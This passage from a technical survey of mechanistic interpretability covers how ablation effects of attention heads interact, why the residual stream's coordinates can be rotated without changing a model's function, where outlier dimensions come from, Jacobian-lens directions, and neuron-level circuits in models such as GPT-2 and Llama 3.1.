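where I(A, B) is whatever is needed to balance the equation. In the OR gate this reads 1 = 0 + 0 + 1, and in the AND gate 1 = 1 + 1 − 1. The signs are the reverse of those for INT, so here a positive value means that the parts can cover for each other.

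Three parts have three single effects, three pair terms and one term for the trio, which is whatever remains of their combined effect after subtracting the other six. The same procedure works for any number of removable parts, including pieces of weight matrices. Vaidvanathan et al. and Gong et al. each prove a version of it for attention heads. The expansion gives the exact effect of every combination of ablations, whereas a list of Shapley values can give wrong predictions for some of them.

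The expansion has one term for every group of heads. That is about 67 million terms for the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit, and about 2 × 10^43 for all 144 heads in the model. Calculating every term requires the result of every possible ablation, so the full expansion only restates those results. It is an explanation only if most of the terms are negligible or follow some pattern.

Wang and colleagues found this problem when they tested whether their circuit was complete. They required the circuit and the full model to respond alike when any subset of the circuit's heads was knocked out. They could not try every subset. The circuit passed when they knocked out random subsets and whole classes of heads, but a search that added heads one by one to maximize the mismatch found subsets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

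Researchers have tried several ways to shorten the expansion. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) keeps only the single and pair terms, because even the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 form 4,096 subsets. This works where interactions within larger groups are weak. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) adds pair and triple terms to a trained dictionary of features, so that "star" and "coffee" together can represent Starbucks and not just a star and some coffee. All combinations share a small set of interaction directions, which keeps the number of parameters manageable.

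Gong and colleagues instead measure the sum of many terms at once. They measure a head's ablation effect in the intact model, remove the name movers, and measure it again. The change equals the sum of all pair and group interactions that link the head to the name movers, and it requires only two runs per head plus two shared ones. When they ranked heads by how much their effects grew, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups are specific to the name movers. The method requires knowing in advance which heads to remove.

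A result about input features suggests that keeping the interacting groups small is not enough to make a network easy to explain. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies the search for the smallest set of input features that provably fixes a network's prediction. If the network is a plain sum of functions of single features, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of features. If it also contains functions of a few features at a time, the search can be as hard as for an unrestricted network. The paper gives an efficient method for cases where the groups overlap very little.

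### Summarising an interaction in one number

Many tools report one signed number for each pair of parts. A positive number is supposed to mean that the parts work together (synergy), and a negative one that they duplicate each other (redundancy). *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves that such scores fail for a simple function of three binary inputs, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

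Suppose we know some of the three inputs and replace the rest with coin flips. The average output is 1/2 unless we know all three, so no single input or pair carries any information about the output. All the single and pair terms in the expansion are therefore 0, and the three-way term is 1/2 or −1/2, depending on the inputs. One family of pair scores keeps interactions of different sizes separate, so it gives every pair 0 and misses the three-way effect. Another family spreads that effect over the pairs and gives each one 1/4 or −1/4. Because the sign depends on the inputs, the same mechanism looks like cooperation in one case and duplication in another.

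Aghilar and colleagues propose three numbers per part instead. A part's unique contribution is the smallest gain from adding it to any combination of the other parts. Its redundancy is the gain from adding it alone minus that smallest gain, and its synergy is the largest gain minus the gain from adding it alone. Unlike Shapley values, these numbers distinguish a head in the OR gate from a head in the AND gate. The head in the OR gate scores 0 for unique contribution, 1 for redundancy and 0 for synergy, while the head in the AND gate scores 0, 0 and 1.

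They describe the theorem as an exact failure on one function, not an impossibility result for all functions. Their three numbers are also a summary, since a maximum or minimum does not identify the combination that produced it. When they tried all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the indirect-object circuit, the three name movers scored higher for synergy with one another (0.27 on average) than for redundancy (0.17), although all three heads do the same job. Each pair score is the largest value over all combinations of the other heads, so the same pair can score for both synergy and redundancy.

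Whether two parts interact can depend on the scale used to measure the output. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) discusses a model with two binary inputs whose logit is β(A + B − 1.5). With β = 10, the logit is −15 when both inputs are off, −5 when one is on, and 5 when both are on. Turning on either input adds 10 regardless of the other, so INT is 5 + 5 + 5 − 15 = 0. As probabilities, the same outputs are about 0, 0.007 and 0.993, almost exactly those of an AND gate, and INT is 0.98. Neither scale is wrong, so anyone who claims that two heads interact has to state which one they mean.

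### How far the two measures disagree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues calculated NIE and PIE for every attention head in several models and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement (one word changes between singular and plural) | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
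| Indirect object (the two names swap) | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Picking a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object (three unrelated names) | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object (three unrelated names) | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Picking a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The second and fifth rows concern the same task in the same model, so the choice of a′ alone can decide whether the two measures agree. With three unrelated names, some of the most important heads in GPT-2 small change places dramatically (the first part of a head's number is its layer, and ranks are out of 144):

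| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | INT | NIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Detects the repeated name | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |

The name movers resemble parts of an OR gate, and the two heads that help rule out "John" resemble parts of an AND gate. Head 9.6 appears to harm performance when judged by NIE, the usual measure, but its PIE is the second highest in the model.

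Interactions between large groups can be just as strong. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating the 118 other heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. The other heads therefore have no single contribution to enter in a sum, because they support the right name when the circuit is intact and the wrong name when it is ablated.

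### When interactions can be ignored

Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive a limit on the size of INT. Let δM be the change in the head's output between the two inputs, and δB the change in everything else that reaches the residual stream at that point. Then

|INT| ≤ size of δM × size of δB × greatest curvature

Curvature here means the second derivative of the output with respect to the stream, and the bound uses the greatest curvature in the region between the four runs. For example, suppose the output is the square of the stream, so the curvature is 2 everywhere. If the stream starts at 0 and the head and the bypass each add 1, INT is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, which equals the product of the two additions and the curvature, 1 × 1 × 2.

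The bound applies to models built from smooth functions, which include GPT-2 but not networks with ReLUs. In either kind of network, INT is exactly zero if changing the input leaves the head or its bypass unchanged, or if the effects of moving the two add up. They always add up when the rest of the model acts as a linear function plus a constant over the region between the runs.

This explains why similar prompts give similar rankings. When δM is small, NIE and PIE shrink along with INT, so a small δM alone doesn't make interactions unimportant. But a small δB shrinks INT while leaving the head's own effect mostly unchanged. Vaidvanathan and colleagues experimented on six heads, moving each head's activation towards its value on the other input. INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the theory predicts.

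Tracr compiles short human-written programs into transformer weights. Researchers often use the resulting models as benchmarks because they know the correct circuits. In 99 of 129 such programs, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable along its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects have little opportunity to combine. A method can therefore do well on these models even if it can't handle the interactions in trained ones.

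Checking whether interactions matter for a given head doesn't require estimating the curvature, because INT takes four runs, two of which are the same for every head. Very similar prompts make INT small, but they can also hide part of the circuit. When the other sentence only swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, and none of the four induction heads, which help detect the repetition, ranks in the top 26 by NIE. When it has three unrelated names instead, one of those heads ranks second.

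### A diagnostic, not a nuisance

Ranking heads by PIE excludes the interactions and restores the name movers to the top, but it loses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. All nine of these heads are in the top 26 by NIE, but only one is by PIE, at rank 19. Their signal is useful only when the rest of the circuit is also processing the clean sentence, so nearly all of their importance is in INT.

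Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should report INT as a finding in its own right, as epidemiologists already do with interactions. They cite a study in which drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk of a stomach infection for younger people and lower it for older ones, so an average effect would have hidden the main result. In a model, a large INT suggests that a head's effect depends on the prompt, and that ranking heads one at a time may miss mechanisms that appear only when several are removed together.

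But INT measures a head's interaction with everything else and doesn't identify its partners. Four of the backup heads behave much like name movers, and all four have negative INT, as one would expect if they duplicated the name movers. Yet removing the name movers barely changed the ablation effect of three of them. Head 10.2, another backup, has an INT of only −0.07, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The "backup" heads therefore relate to the name movers in quite different ways, and finding this out required removing heads in groups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could interpret the INT values partly because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do. They warn that INT may mix many relationships together in models with a less clear division of labour.

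The circuit that picks a later year contains a previously undocumented interaction. No one had published group ablations for this circuit. Removing one early MLP layer alone lowered the model's score by 0.374, and removing the next alone lowered it by 0.517, which adds up to 0.891. Removing both lowered it by 1.107. Earlier work had described the early MLP layers largely as a chain in which each depends on those before it. In a pure chain, removing two layers should lower the score by less than the sum of their separate effects, so the larger drop suggests that each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other.

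## Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream

Researchers can split a model's output by coordinate as well as by component. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 coordinates at each token position. A component that reads the stream takes weighted sums of these coordinates, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each one contributes to each sum. But a large contribution does not by itself show that a coordinate matters. The contributions depend on the choice of axes, and rotating the axes need not change anything the model computes.

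### The same function in other coordinates

Suppose we multiply every residual stream vector h in a trained transformer by the same rotation matrix R. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, and its transpose, written Rᵀ, undoes it. To compensate, we change the weights:

- The embedding matrix E becomes RE, so the stream starts out rotated.
- Every matrix A that reads from the stream becomes ARᵀ.
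- Every matrix B that writes to the stream becomes RB, and any bias added to the stream rotates in the same way.
- The unembedding matrix U becomes URᵀ.

A component that used to receive Ah now receives (ARᵀ)(Rh) = Ah, so it computes what it did before. If it used to add By to the stream, it now adds RBy. The new stream is Rh + RBy = R(h + By), which is the old one rotated. The same argument applies to each later layer, and the final logits are (URᵀ)(Rh) = Uh, so the two models give the same output on every text.

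This requires a normalisation step that treats all directions alike. RMSNorm divides the stream by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length, and a rotation preserves length. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so the rotation must leave the vector (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged, as van Nierop (2024) shows in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists gains, the learned scales for individual coordinates, among the things that can prevent the weights from absorbing a rotation. In a trained model, one can remove this obstacle by multiplying the gains into the next reading matrix before rotating.

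With LayerNorm, a stream of d dimensions still has (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 independent rotations by van Nierop's count, which is 293,761 for GPT-2 small. The same rotation must apply to the whole stream because every layer adds its output to the same running vector. The hidden layer of an MLP cannot be rotated freely in this way because of its nonlinear function.

### Two exact splits of one output

Take a stream with two coordinates, h = (3, 1), and a component that reads it with the weights w = (1, 0). The component receives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees and rotate the weights to match:

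| | Original axes | Axes turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| h | (3, 1) | (2.83, −1.41) |
| w | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Contribution of the first coordinate | 3 | 2 |
| Contribution of the second coordinate | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 |

Both splits are exact. Other angles give other splits. The first coordinate's share can be anything from about −0.08 to 3.08, and the second coordinate contributes the rest.

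Each split also predicts its own ablations correctly. Setting the first coordinate to zero lowers the total by 3 on the original axes and by 2 on the rotated ones. The results differ because the first ablation removes the part of h along the original axis and the second removes the part along the diagonal. In earlier sections, head contributions mispredicted ablations because removing a head changed the outputs of later layers. That doesn't happen here, but unless something singles out one set of coordinates, the contributions only describe the coordinates we chose. "The first coordinate produces the whole output" is true of one network and false of another that computes the same function.

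Separately trained models seem to end up with differently oriented residual streams. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, trained from different random starting points. It uses sparse autoencoders, trained dictionaries that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features plus an error. A dictionary from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than guessing their average would. After one fitted rotation, it accounted for 85% to 99% of their variance, and the fitted rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations. The features' firing patterns still matched only partly, with an agreement score that rose from 0.01–0.07 to 0.25–0.44.

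### Outlier dimensions

If no axis is special, a feature should point in a random direction relative to the axes and contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, or 3% in a stream with 1,280 dimensions. Tim Dettmers found instead that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried to explain why these outliers line up with coordinates. They studied a 200-million-parameter model at Anthropic and counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. On a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, a typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 dimensions, and the outliers grew across the model's layers.

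A threshold of 6 is somewhat arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is the average fourth power of the values' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. They calculated the kurtosis of the 1,280 coordinates in each token's vector and averaged it over many tokens.

For a stream without special axes, the expected kurtosis is 3. The standard way to pick a random direction is to draw every coordinate from the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and then rescale the vector, so the coordinates of a feature in a random direction look like Gaussian samples. Scaling or adding Gaussian samples gives Gaussian samples again, so a sum of many such features also looks Gaussian, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. But if 1,279 coordinates are Gaussian with a typical size of 1 and the last one is an outlier of 20,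 the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation would spread the 20 over all the coordinates, at around 0.56 each, and bring the kurtosis back to about 3.

The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but it was almost exactly 3 after Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation. They point out that a value above 3 shows that some axes are special, but a value of 3 doesn't rule this out, because features aligned with the axes could themselves have Gaussian values.

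One possible cause they tested was LayerNorm, which treats coordinates individually. They trained a model with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and has a single learned scale for the whole vector. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Rounding errors were another possible cause of the outliers. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. With the modified normalisation, the model should work equally well in any orientation. The researchers tested this by multiplying all its reading and writing matrices by a random rotation. This changed the loss (the model's prediction error) far less than starting training from different random weights does. A trained transformer can therefore be rotated despite its outliers. The rotated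 model computes the same function, with the outliers spread over all its coordinates.

Rounding could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the stream and undid it when writing. In the "independent rotations" model, each read or write had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the original, and in both the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. But in the shared-rotation model, the activations had heavy tails again once they were rotated into the coordinates that the layers use. With independent rotations, the tails in those coordinates were small and appeared mostly in early layers. The outliers come from the computation inside the layers and become large only when all layers use the same axes.

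### The case against Adam

This left the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training. Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, a widely used optimiser, because it was the strongest remaining operation they knew of that depends on the axes. They had not tested this directly and said another mechanism might be responsible.

Rotating the axes on which the weights are measured changes the step that the Adam optimiser takes, but not the step that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes. SGD changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which lists how quickly the loss changes with each weight. Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). SGD changes them in the ratio 3 to 1. Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, because dividing each gradient by its own size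 leaves only its sign. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (2.83, −1.41), and Adam's first step changes the two coordinates by equal amounts in opposite directions. On the original axes, that step changes only the first weight.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces the problem to Adam's squaring of each gradient entry. Reordering the axes or flipping their signs does no harm, because it changes at most the order of the squares. Rotations generally change the squares themselves. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The two models in a pair stayed indistinguishable under SGD-style training and under a version of Adam with one shared divisor. Under ordinary Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products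 differed by 56%. This confirms that Adam's result depends on the axes, but the experiment rotated coordinates inside the heads rather than in the residual stream, and it did not examine outliers in the stream.

Direct tests with SGD also suggest that Adam is responsible. *S2D* (2026) cites a comparison in which excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 under Adam but stayed much lower under SGD. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, SGD kept excess kurtosis at about 0 throughout, although it needed around 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* reports that optimisers that don't rescale each weight separately greatly reduce outliers in larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters.

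But Adam cannot be the only cause. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025) compares 1.4-billion-parameter models trained with Adam and with Muon, an optimiser that treats a weight matrix as a whole. Singh proves that rotating the coordinates rotates Muon's updates in the same way. Muon lowered the excess kurtosis from 1,819 to 361, still far from 0. It fell to 0.04 when the model also had a single normalisation gain for all coordinates and an extra learned matrix after the embedding. Separate gains aren't necessary for outliers either, since the 2023 model with a single gain had them under Adam. It seems that several parts of a standard training setup can each favour the axes.

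### Unusual, used or meaningful

High kurtosis shows only that some axes are statistically unusual. The model may not use those axes, and even an axis it uses may have no particular meaning. To show that the model uses an axis, researchers have to intervene on it, and to show that the axis has a meaning, they have to find something in the text that its value tracks.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that models do use the outliers, to scale down the other coordinates during normalisation. If four coordinates are all 1, their root mean square is 1, and RMSNorm leaves them unchanged. If the last one rises to 10, the root mean square is about 5.1, and the other three shrink to about 0.2. (The neurons in GPT-2 medium that lower the model's confidence by lengthening the stream work in a similar way.) In models with this pattern, the learned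 gains for the outlier coordinates are tiny (for example, 0.006 where the average is 1), so the outliers contribute little after normalisation.

To test this, Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models with a cap on activation size. Training failed with a cap of 100 or less, but that result is hard to interpret because the cap also affects a separate kind of outlier that attention relies on. In a design that mostly removes those outliers, a cap of 10 raised the final loss only slightly, from 1.957 to 1.960. When they gave this design a small learned gate to do the rescaling directly, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved to 1.951.

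*S2D* argues instead that the extreme size of outliers is mostly an artefact of Adam and serves no necessary function, partly on the grounds that removing them by rotation does not harm performance. The two positions are partly compatible, because a network can depend on something that a different training procedure would never have produced. The success of the gate also suggests that outliers are one of several ways to get the same rescaling. The rotation result is limited evidence that outliers are unnecessary, because rotation preserves the vector's length and RMSNorm still divides by the same number. The causal evidence shows that models use a large component of the stream, but it doesn't explain why that component lies along an axis.

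There is little evidence that these axes mean anything. The same coordinates are large on almost every token in any text, which Qiu and colleagues take as evidence that they do not carry information about particular inputs. An interpreter who ranked coordinates by size would start with those that reveal the least about the input.

### Directions privileged by content

A direction can also be special because of its relation to the model's own weights. In the worked example, h extends 3 units along w. If we rotate the network, h and w rotate together, so this value stays the same. It doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, so it describes the function the network computes.

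In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used a definition of this kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the stream would change the final layer's stream at the same position and all later ones. They averaged the resulting matrix of sensitivities, called a Jacobian, over positions and 1,000 prompts, then multiplied the unembedding matrix by this average. This gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, called a "J-lens vector".

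The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors are not a basis, and there are many ways to write any activation as a sum of them. The researchers therefore look for the closest sum that uses only a few of the vectors, usually at most 25, and only positive coefficients. They call this sum the activation's J-space component. This component and the remainder add up exactly to the activation.

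The J-space component accounts for little of the variance but has a large effect on the model's answers. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's internal vector for each item into its J-space component, which held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then tried to make the model name a different item by exchanging either the J-space components or the remainders, scaled to the same size. Exchanging the J-space components put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders.

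Since the definition selects directions for their effect on words, we would expect them to have some influence on what the model names. Intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out are a harder test. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" without mentioning a spider. Swapping the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 90 prompts with such hidden steps, exchanging J-space components redirected the answer in 61% of trials, and exchanging the remainders did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space.

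The weights also treat these directions differently. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplifies J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions, and some attention heads copy J-lens vectors faithfully from one token position to another. No comparable group of heads stood out after the whole set of J-lens vectors was rotated at random, which preserves their lengths and mutual angles. The set is therefore special because of its orientation relative to the weights, not just its internal geometry.

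The word attached to each vector is a hypothesis about its meaning, and swapping vectors tests that hypothesis. If the vector for "France" stands for France, replacing it with the one for "China" should change the model's answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. All three changed in that example, but across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer was the model's top answer in only 76. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Some processing also bypasses these vectors. Replacing the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" made the model name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author in the language of a Spanish passage, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

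Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the strength of a direction in the averaged Jacobian is exactly the product of three quantities: the average size of its effect, how steady the effect is across token positions, and how consistent it is across contexts. Strength doesn't depend on the share of variance along the direction, so a strong direction can account for little of the variance. But if a direction raises a token's logit in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its effect averages to zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. In four open models, directions chosen by the J-lens were steadier and more consistent than random ones, as the theory predicts. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether the chosen directions form a workspace like the one some neuroscientists propose for the brain.

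In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) splits the residual stream into four parts that add up exactly to it. One part lies along the unembedding row of the token the model is about to predict. The other three are perpendicular to one another and ordered by how much they vary across prompts. In ten models, Guda rotated the activations within one part at a time but left the weights alone, so the rotation changed what the model computed. Rotating the part with the most variation changed the first token of the answer in 64% of prompts and often produced a different kind of response. Rotating the part with the second-most variation usually left the first few tokens intact and changed later content.

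A random set of 12 directions had much weaker effects, but Guda concedes that this is not a clean control. Rotating high-variance directions also tends to move the stream further, because they hold more of it. The boundaries between the parts are not functional divisions. When Guda rotated the most variable directions of the last part, the effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of rotating the part before it.

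## Using individual neurons as the parts

An MLP layer's output is also an exact sum, in which each neuron contributes its activation times its fixed output vector:

MLP output = (activation 1 × output vector 1) + (activation 2 × output vector 2) + …

with one more term for the bias, if the model has one. The sum holds for every input, provided one recomputes the activations. It also predicts one kind of intervention correctly. Neurons in the same layer don't read from one another, so removing one changes the layer's output by exactly its term, although later layers may then respond. The harder question is whether a single neuron is a sensible part to study. Many interpretability researchers have assumed that it is not, but work published in 2026 has reopened the question.

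### Why a rotation changes the result

Suppose two ReLU neurons receive the inputs 3 and 1. Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged and the activations are (3, 1). If we instead turn the axes by 45 degrees before applying the ReLU, as in the previous section's example, the inputs become (2.83, −1.41). The ReLU sets the negative coordinate to zero, leaving (2.83, 0), and turning the axes back gives (2, 2). The next matrix cannot recover 3 and 1 from (2, 2), because the ReLU has erased one coordinate.

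Many current models, including Meta's Llama models, use a gated MLP layer. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the stream, passes one through a smooth nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. Each neuron still does this separately, so the neurons' axes remain special. The activation can now be strongly negative as well as positive, and researchers often treat the two signs as different signals.

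### The case against neurons

Early doubts about using neurons as the parts came from image networks. Researchers had been interpreting a neuron by looking at the images that activate it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did the same for random directions, which are random weighted combinations of neurons. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. A larger network trained on photographs gave similar results. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in the individual neurons.

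They judged the images by eye, however, and people can find a common theme in many small sets of similar pictures. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead used a fixed list of 1,197 concepts, such as objects, parts, materials and colours, and images in which people had marked the regions showing them. For each unit, they compared the marked regions with the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the area the two covered together. This is a low threshold, but they report that other thresholds led to the same qualitative results.

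They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though the rotated layer held exactly the same information. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. A longer paper on the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), adds that for most concepts the best single unit matched better than the best direction after a rotation. In this network, the units matched far more of the concepts that people had named than random directions did, although random directions may well have recognisable top images, as Szegedy and colleagues found.

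A neuron can pass this test and still respond to other things. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether it was detecting some subtle feature that cats and cars share, they looked at images optimised to activate it, and found separate signs of whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Such neurons make a network's connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues also found many neurons with one clear meaning, such as detectors for curves at a particular angle. They hoped that researchers could "unfold" the others into pure features, or train networks that don't have them.

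*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider and Rizwan, 2025) found that in language models, too, even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept also respond to others. Different concepts tended to produce different ranges of activation in the same neuron. Changing a neuron only when its activation fell within one concept's range did much less damage to the model's other abilities than switching the neuron off altogether.

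Concepts can also be spread over several neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined a layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B as the model translated the Russian word for "red". The model activated three neurons in that layer, all of which also respond to unrelated things, and had no neuron there dedicated to the colour.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are wide substitute layers that learn to predict an MLP layer's output using only a few active features at a time. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they picked the feature and the neuron that best indicated the phrase. In the text that activated each one most, the feature was responding to the phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none. The neurons still separated texts with and without the phrase very well, scoring 0.988 where 1 is perfect.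 So a neuron can carry information about a phrase even when something else activates it most.

### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on subject–verb agreement. The model should prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Some sentences had a phrase between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 sentence pairs to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

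They gave each neuron a score for its effect on the logit difference between the two verb forms. A neuron received a separate score at each token position, so the same neuron can appear in a circuit more than once. They kept the neurons with the highest scores and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. Two measures describe how well a circuit does, where each quantity is an average logit difference:

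faithfulness = (only the circuit kept − all ablated) / (full model − all ablated)

completeness = (only the circuit ablated − all ablated) / (full model − all ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model and 0 with every neuron ablated. If it is 3.8 with only the neurons outside the circuit ablated and 0.4 with only the circuit's neurons ablated, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.1. The ablations apply only to the type of component being tested, so the attention heads keep running in a test of neurons.

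Arora and colleagues made two changes to the usual method. One was to use the activations inside an MLP layer as the neurons, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier work had often used the coordinates of the layer's output, but these are coordinates of the residual stream and have no nonlinear function of their own. If one neuron carries a signal, a circuit made of activations can include it as a single part. A circuit made of output coordinates needs many parts, because the neuron's output vector usually spreads over many of the stream's 4,096 coordinates.

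Arora and colleagues also changed the scoring. The usual rule, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other, and averages the model's sensitivity along the way. This took ten backward passes through the model, and the results can be noisy in deep networks. They replaced it with RelP, which takes one backward pass and treats the nonlinear parts of the model as frozen. RelP also halves the gradient wherever a gated neuron multiplies two numbers. Without this step, it would credit the full product of 3 × 4 to the 3 and again to the 4, for a total of 24 instead of 12.

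With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with roughly 459,000 neurons at each token position. The circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features, and they needed no error term because the sum over neurons is exact. RelP only selected the neurons, and the final tests ran on the original model. Using activations instead of outputs also gave much smaller circuits in two Gemma 2 models.

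### Steering from Austin to other capitals

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For this question they found 257 neurons with high scores and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. An automatic system had written these descriptions in earlier work. The 23 neurons fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that researchers at Anthropic had found in a different model, using trained features instead of neurons.

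To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each one by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

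These interventions show that small sets of neurons can control a behaviour, and that some sets correspond to recognisable steps in the model's reasoning.

### A role on one task is not a meaning

The results do not show that each neuron has one meaning. The cat-and-car neuron would look like a pure cat detector to someone who tested it only on pictures of cats. Similarly, the agreement sentences follow four templates that don't involve most of a neuron's other uses, so ablating the neuron on these sentences cannot reveal those uses.

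Arora and colleagues examined some of the important neurons in an agreement circuit by looking at the texts that activate them most:

| Neuron | Strongest positive activations | Strongest negative activations |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 30, no. 11158 | The English pronoun "it" | Various Russian nouns and pronouns |
| Layer 30, no. 13476 | The end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" | Plural verbs and nouns in languages other than English |
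| Layer 19, no. 12056 | Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to" | Plural subjects in English |

All three relate to grammatical number, so it makes sense that they are in the circuit, but none has a simple meaning. The groups in the Dallas example also don't fit their names exactly. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". The names describe only what the neurons contribute to this question.

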